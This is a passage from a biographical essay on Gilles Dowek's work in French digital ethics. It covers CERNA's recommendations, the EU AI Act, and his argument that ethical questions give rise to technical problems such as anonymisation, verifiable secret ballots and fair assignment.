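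Such explanations would have helped newspaper readers in the summer of 2017. That June, Facebook researchers described chatbots that they had trained to negotiate with each other. The bots drifted away from normal English because nothing in the training rewarded them for keeping to it. Some newspapers reported that the machines had invented a secret language and that alarmed engineers had shut them down. Stories like this draw attention away from more mundane problems, such as a hiring model that rejects most applicants from one district. They also tempt researchers to speak as experts on subjects outside their expertise. According to the article in *POLÉTHIS*, CERNA's general position is that researchers should talk to the media without creating "unjustified dreams or fears".

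CERNA's own reasoning can be used against the limit. In both reports it argued that nobody can predict well what digital research will lead to, and if so, nobody can be very sure which possibilities are implausible. Experts can also quickly change their minds about what is plausible. Within three years, the robotics report's drafters had become less hesitant to predict that armed robots would make their own decisions. Plausibility is also a poor filter on its own because it ignores how bad an outcome would be, whereas people insure their houses against fires they don't expect because the damage would be so great.

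The limit was reasonable for a short guide to everyday research, and a list of remote catastrophes would probably have lost CERNA many of its readers. But CERNA could easily have named the scenarios it was leaving out, explained why, and promised to reconsider them after a few years.

### From recommendations to law

The report had some readers outside CERNA. Béranger (2020), in *La responsabilité sociétale de l'intelligence artificielle*, devoted one annex to its recommendations and another to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Fort (2023), in *Éthique et données*, recommended the report to students, but first quoted the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff's warning that breaking a code of ethics has no consequences and that, in experiments, reading ethics guidelines had no significant influence on software developers' decisions. Fort advised beginning the discussion of a project without any checklist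 and using one only as a complement.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires several of the things CERNA recommended, though only for certain systems. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit, education and medicine as high-risk. Their suppliers must examine the training data for bias, as in DON-1, and make the systems record events automatically, as in DON-4 and RES-1. They must tell customers each system's intended purpose and known limits, which is close to RES-2. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which was the worry behind DEC-1. The Act addresses the problem in DON-3 by allowing suppliers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. It contains no general equivalent of the learning switch in CON-1 or the duty to consult in CON-2.

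These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. A laboratory that never puts its system on the market therefore has no such duties even after those dates, and CERNA wrote its recommendations primarily for laboratories.

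## Dowek's own argument about research ethics, and his later committee work

On 23 May 2017 Dowek had a 25-minute talk, "Éthique et algorithmes", on the programme at the Académie des sciences. In his abstract, he noted that people sometimes see research ethics as a constraint that citizens, including researchers, impose on research. He wanted to show that ethical questions also produce new scientific and technical problems, as computer security questions had recently done.

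Computer security is a good precedent. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, a short exchange of messages for two computers to prove their identities to each other. It looked sound until 1995, when Gavin Lowe found that an intruder could use it to impersonate one of them. An everyday worry about impostors had led to a hard question in logic, close to Dowek's own subject, about how to prove that a protocol has no such flaw.

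CERNA's president, Dauchet, helped organise the event, and its programme opens with the same claim as Dowek's. The next speaker, Serge Abiteboul, made a similar point about data. Dowek added four examples: privacy, electronic voting, the fairness of algorithms and the justification of decisions. He gave each only a phrase in the abstract, so the technical details below come from the general history of these problems.

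### From privacy to anonymisation

If a hospital gives researchers its records, deleting the names isn't enough to hide who the patients are. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the governor of Massachusetts in a file of medical records with the names removed by comparing dates of birth, sex and postcodes with the electoral roll. After that, researchers needed an exact definition of what it means for a published result to protect someone.

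One answer, from 2006, is differential privacy. It requires any published result to be almost as likely whatever one person's record contains. If D and D′ are two databases that differ only in one person's record, M is the method of publication and S is any set of possible results, then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives better protection. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have taken drugs, and everyone secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, while those who get tails toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user then says yes with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4, so e^ε is 3 and a yes proves little about the person who gave it. But if 40% of a large group say yes, the researchers can work out that about 30% have taken drugs, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40. In a small group, the coin tosses would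 make this estimate unreliable. Researchers can calculate how much accuracy is lost at a given level of privacy, but people still have to decide how much privacy is enough.

### A secret ballot that the voter can check

A ballot must be secret, yet the voter must be able to check that it was counted. If officials publish everyone's name and vote, anyone can check the count but nothing is secret. If they publish only the totals, voters have to trust them. With paper ballots, observers can watch the box and the counting, but nobody can watch what happens inside a computer in the same way. Officials could give each voter a private number and publish the votes beside the numbers, but then a voter could use the number to prove their vote to someone who had paid for it.

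Cryptographers found a way to publish the ballots in encrypted form. In one common method, a vote v is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the voter's device turns it into the pair

(g^r, g^v × h^r),

where g and h are public numbers, r is a random number that the device picks, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Because r is random, two yes votes look different. The voter can check that her encrypted ballot is on the public list, but other people can't read it.

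The officials never need to open it either. When they multiply all the ballots together, the exponents add up, so the product is an encryption of the total. If three people vote 1, 0 and 1, decrypting the product gives g², which means two yes votes. Anyone can repeat the multiplication. Several officials each hold part of the key, so none of them can open a ballot alone. Each ballot also needs a proof that it contains 0 or 1 and not, say, 50. Researchers in Nancy developed Belenios, a voting system that works broadly this way.

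A dishonest device could still encrypt the wrong vote. To catch it, the voter can have the device reveal r, check the ballot, throw it away and make a new one. The device has no way to predict which ballots she will test.

Dowek mentioned that researchers had also studied the limits of voting protocols. One limit involves r, because a voter who knows it can give it to a buyer, who can then recompute the ballot and see how she voted. In 2006 a group of French cryptographers proved that, unless some of the communication is private, no protocol can both let everyone verify the count and leave voters without this kind of proof of their vote. Polling booths are also quite effective at preventing others from watching a voter, but no protocol can stop a relative from doing so at home.

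Politicians still had questions about electronic voting after these results. In 2021 a rapporteur of the Assemblée nationale asked the president of CNNum, the national digital council, about the main technical issues and said that citizens constantly asked about them. Dowek also became a member of CNNum.

### Fair places and good reasons

Dowek used Admission Post-Bac (APB), the national system that assigned French school-leavers to places in higher education, as an example when discussing fairness. For some oversubscribed degree courses, APB chose by lot among applicants with the same priority. Many people thought this unfair because a student's work at school made no difference. Others could reply that a lottery at least gives each of these applicants the same chance.

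Computer scientists can show which demands in that dispute are compatible, but they can't settle it. Suppose that Anne, Bilal and Chloé are applying for three places, one each in law, history and sociology. Anne likes history best, then law. Bilal and Chloé both like law best, then history. The law course ranks Anne first, Chloé second and Bilal third, while the history course ranks Bilal first, Anne second and Chloé third. If nobody may lose a place to someone with lower priority, the only possible result is that Anne gets law, Bilal gets history and Chloé gets sociology. Anne and Bilal would both be happier if they swapped, but then Bilal would have the law place even though Chloé wanted it and ranked above him. No assignment here can respect the priorities without leaving two students who would rather swap. Someone has to choose between these two kinds of fairness, and for APB that was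 the ministry's job.

Dowek's last example was how to justify a judgement or decision. Like fairness, he counted this among the problems that researchers didn't yet know how to solve. In his own field, a justification is a formal proof. A neural network's decision comes with no such proof, and a full record of its calculations would be far too long to read. The technical problem is to find an explanation that is short and true, or to show when none exists.

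Dowek returned to this problem in a later seminar, *Ethical challenges for artificial intelligence* (Dowek, 2022). In the abstract, he wrote that a program's decisions must be intelligible to the various people involved if there is to be accountability. Explanation therefore matters whether or not it leads to interesting research.

### Questions that don't become technical

The 2017 argument gives researchers a selfish reason to take ethics seriously, which probably persuades sceptical researchers better than moralising would. It is weaker as an explanation of why ethics matters, because privacy would deserve respect even if anonymisation raised no interesting research problems. Many of CERNA's own recommendations, such as separating expert statements from personal opinions, are unlikely to lead to new theorems, so a researcher who cares only about good problems could ignore them.

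The argument also helps little in deciding whether to build a system at all. Suppose a laboratory is developing face recognition for the police, and critics point out that it makes more mistakes with dark-skinned women. The researchers may solve this technical problem, but the police would then have a system that can follow everyone in the street equally well. People who objected to being followed would be worse off than before, and would have lost one of their best arguments.

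Tréguer (2022), in *Face à l'automatisation des bureaucraties d'État, l'accommodement ou le refus ?*, raised a similar issue about automation in government. He described how, in the face of resistance, rules to make algorithms transparent, explainable and open to audit were making a strong comeback. As his title suggests, the alternative to such accommodation is refusal. Dowek's examples are all of accommodation, since in each he starts from a system that somebody wants and asks how to make it acceptable.

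Dowek's mention of the limits of voting protocols is a partial answer. A proof that a protocol can't prevent vote-buying is a good reason to keep polling booths for national elections. Research can therefore support a decision to reject a protocol, but a parliament still has to decide how much vote-buying is too much.

Dowek had already written about such choices with Abiteboul in *Le temps des algorithmes*, a book for general readers published in January 2017, four months before the lecture. In a newsletter that May, Pitte (2017) introduced an interview with them and concluded that the spread of algorithms would require decisions that were also "choices of society". Their publisher presented algorithms as solutions that are not neutral.

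The book appeared in English in 2020 as *The Age of Algorithms*. In *Living in the Algorithmic Age*, a post for the book's publication, Abiteboul and Dowek (2020) wrote that algorithms have no intentions of their own, because people designed them: "They are what we want them to be." In the chapter *The Responsibility of Algorithms* (2020), they gave the example of a payroll program that could easily be changed to give a bonus to employees of a certain nationality or skin colour, which they considered just as wrong as a person doing it by hand.

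The payroll case is clear because somebody chose to discriminate. In the previous section's hiring model, nobody did, yet the model accepted far more people from one group. Such a model isn't what anyone wanted it to be, so the slogan fits ordinary programs better than learned ones. "We" is also vague, since the bank's customers didn't design the program that refuses them a loan. The two men recognized this kind of power in *Fairness, Transparency, and Diversity* (2020), where they wrote that fairness is even more critical when algorithms exercise power, with a bank loan as their example.

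They also asked whether algorithms should replace judges in deciding sentences, and answered "not yet", according to *The Age of Algorithms*, Haack's (2021) review of the English edition. This directly answers whether to use a system, and shows that Dowek didn't think everything technically possible should happen at once. But "not yet" suggests that better algorithms could change the answer, whereas someone who believes that only a human being may send another to prison would say "never". On the last page, as Haack quotes it, they left the future to their readers: "The choice is ours." They didn't have a procedure for making that choice, which is what committees and parliaments provide. Because both men signed the book, none of these sentences is evidence of what Dowek thought apart from Abiteboul.

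### Can an algorithm have values?

On 25 September 2020, Dowek gave an hour-long talk on ethics at a meeting about machine learning for computer scientists. In the abstract, he wrote that computing raises ethical questions very different from those that medicine has raised since Hippocrates, such as whether a non-human being like an algorithm or a robot can have values. That question led to the one he found most unexpected, what makes human beings singular, which people thought they had already answered.

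Whether a program can have values depends on what "have" means. A university admissions program that puts local applicants first contains a value because someone decided that living nearby should count and wrote that into the rules, but the program doesn't care about local people. If having values requires caring about something, this program has none, and humans keep their special position. If values only need to guide behaviour consistently, many programs have them, and anyone who thinks humans are singular needs another reason. The obvious candidates are creativity, emotions and consciousness, which all have chapters in Dowek's book with Abiteboul.

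Dowek asked the same two questions in his 2022 seminar abstract, again without answering them. He also wrote a chapter on the subject for *Pour une éthique du numérique*, a collective book published the same year. Its editors, Germain, Kirchner and Tessier (2022), summarised him as arguing that digital ethics is especially complex because it must study tensions between people's moral values and those found in a programmed object. This suggests he was willing to speak of values in programs, at least in the weaker sense. It is compatible with the earlier claim that algorithms have no intentions, since a value can get into a program through its designers. It also makes ethics more than a source of technical problems, because people have to agree on a value before anyone can program it.

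### CERNA's last reports and CNPEN

CERNA published little for a commission that lasted most of a decade. Dauchet, its president for six years, recalled in his preface to a publication by Germain and colleagues that the commission had great trouble producing opinions at first, because its subjects attracted less interest then and were harder to define. CERNA also held about a dozen public study days, which drew a thousand participants in all.

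After its reports on robotics and machine learning, CERNA produced one on digital sovereignty, the ability of a country and its citizens to stay in control of their choices and values. Institut Sapiens (2020) cites it as a 38-page text by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and others, dated 27 May 2018. The citation doesn't name the others, so it is unclear whether Dowek contributed. In November 2018 CCNE, the national bioethics committee, published a report on digital technology and health that a working group had prepared with CERNA's help. CERNA worked on conversational agents until 2019, and its successor took over that subject.

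CERNA's successor was CNPEN, the national pilot committee for digital ethics. In July 2019 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked the president of CCNE to set it up, and it first met on 4 December. CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2020) lists Dowek among the committee's 27 members. Claude Kirchner, his co-author on the 2009 report, was the committee's director. Of the six people who had drafted the robotics report, all except Dauchet were also members.

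CNPEN drafted and debated its opinions much as CERNA had, though the full committee met monthly rather than every two months. But its questions came from the government and were no longer only about research. The first three referrals concerned conversational agents, self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis with AI.

CNPEN soon faced a case that fits Dowek's argument but also shows its limits. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments wanted phones to warn people who had been near an infected person without recording where everybody went. Cryptographers, including some at Inria, designed protocols in which phones exchanged random codes that changed every few minutes. They disagreed about whether a central server or the phones themselves should work out who was at risk. Warning people without tracking them was a technical problem with an ethical origin, but no protocol could determine whether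 the state should offer such an app, or whether an employer might pressure staff to install it. In May 2020 CNPEN gave ministers an opinion on such tools.

Dowek was a member of CNPEN when it issued this opinion, but two other sources are clearer evidence of what he did himself. POLÉTHIS's *Programme du 4e colloque interdisciplinaire d'éthique POLETHIS* (2020) lists him, as a CNPEN member, to give the opening lecture, on the idea of responsibility in a computerised society. The other source is his chapter in the 2022 book. The book also contains a manifesto in which CNPEN's members called for a permanent committee whose independence would be essential.

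The government created this committee, CCNEN, by decree in May 2024. Kirchner became its president in February 2025, and CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) announced its twenty other members on 9 September, seven weeks after Dowek's death. They include Chatila, Grinbaum and Tessier, who helped draft the robotics report. Inria's president had proposed Mireille Régnier, who chairs COERLE, the institute's operational ethics committee. It is unknown whether anyone had considered Dowek for a seat.

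In the announcement, Kirchner called ethics an aid to progress and the opposite of a brake. Dowek's 2017 argument was similar, but it concerned new problems for scientists, while Kirchner was talking about innovations that benefit everyone.
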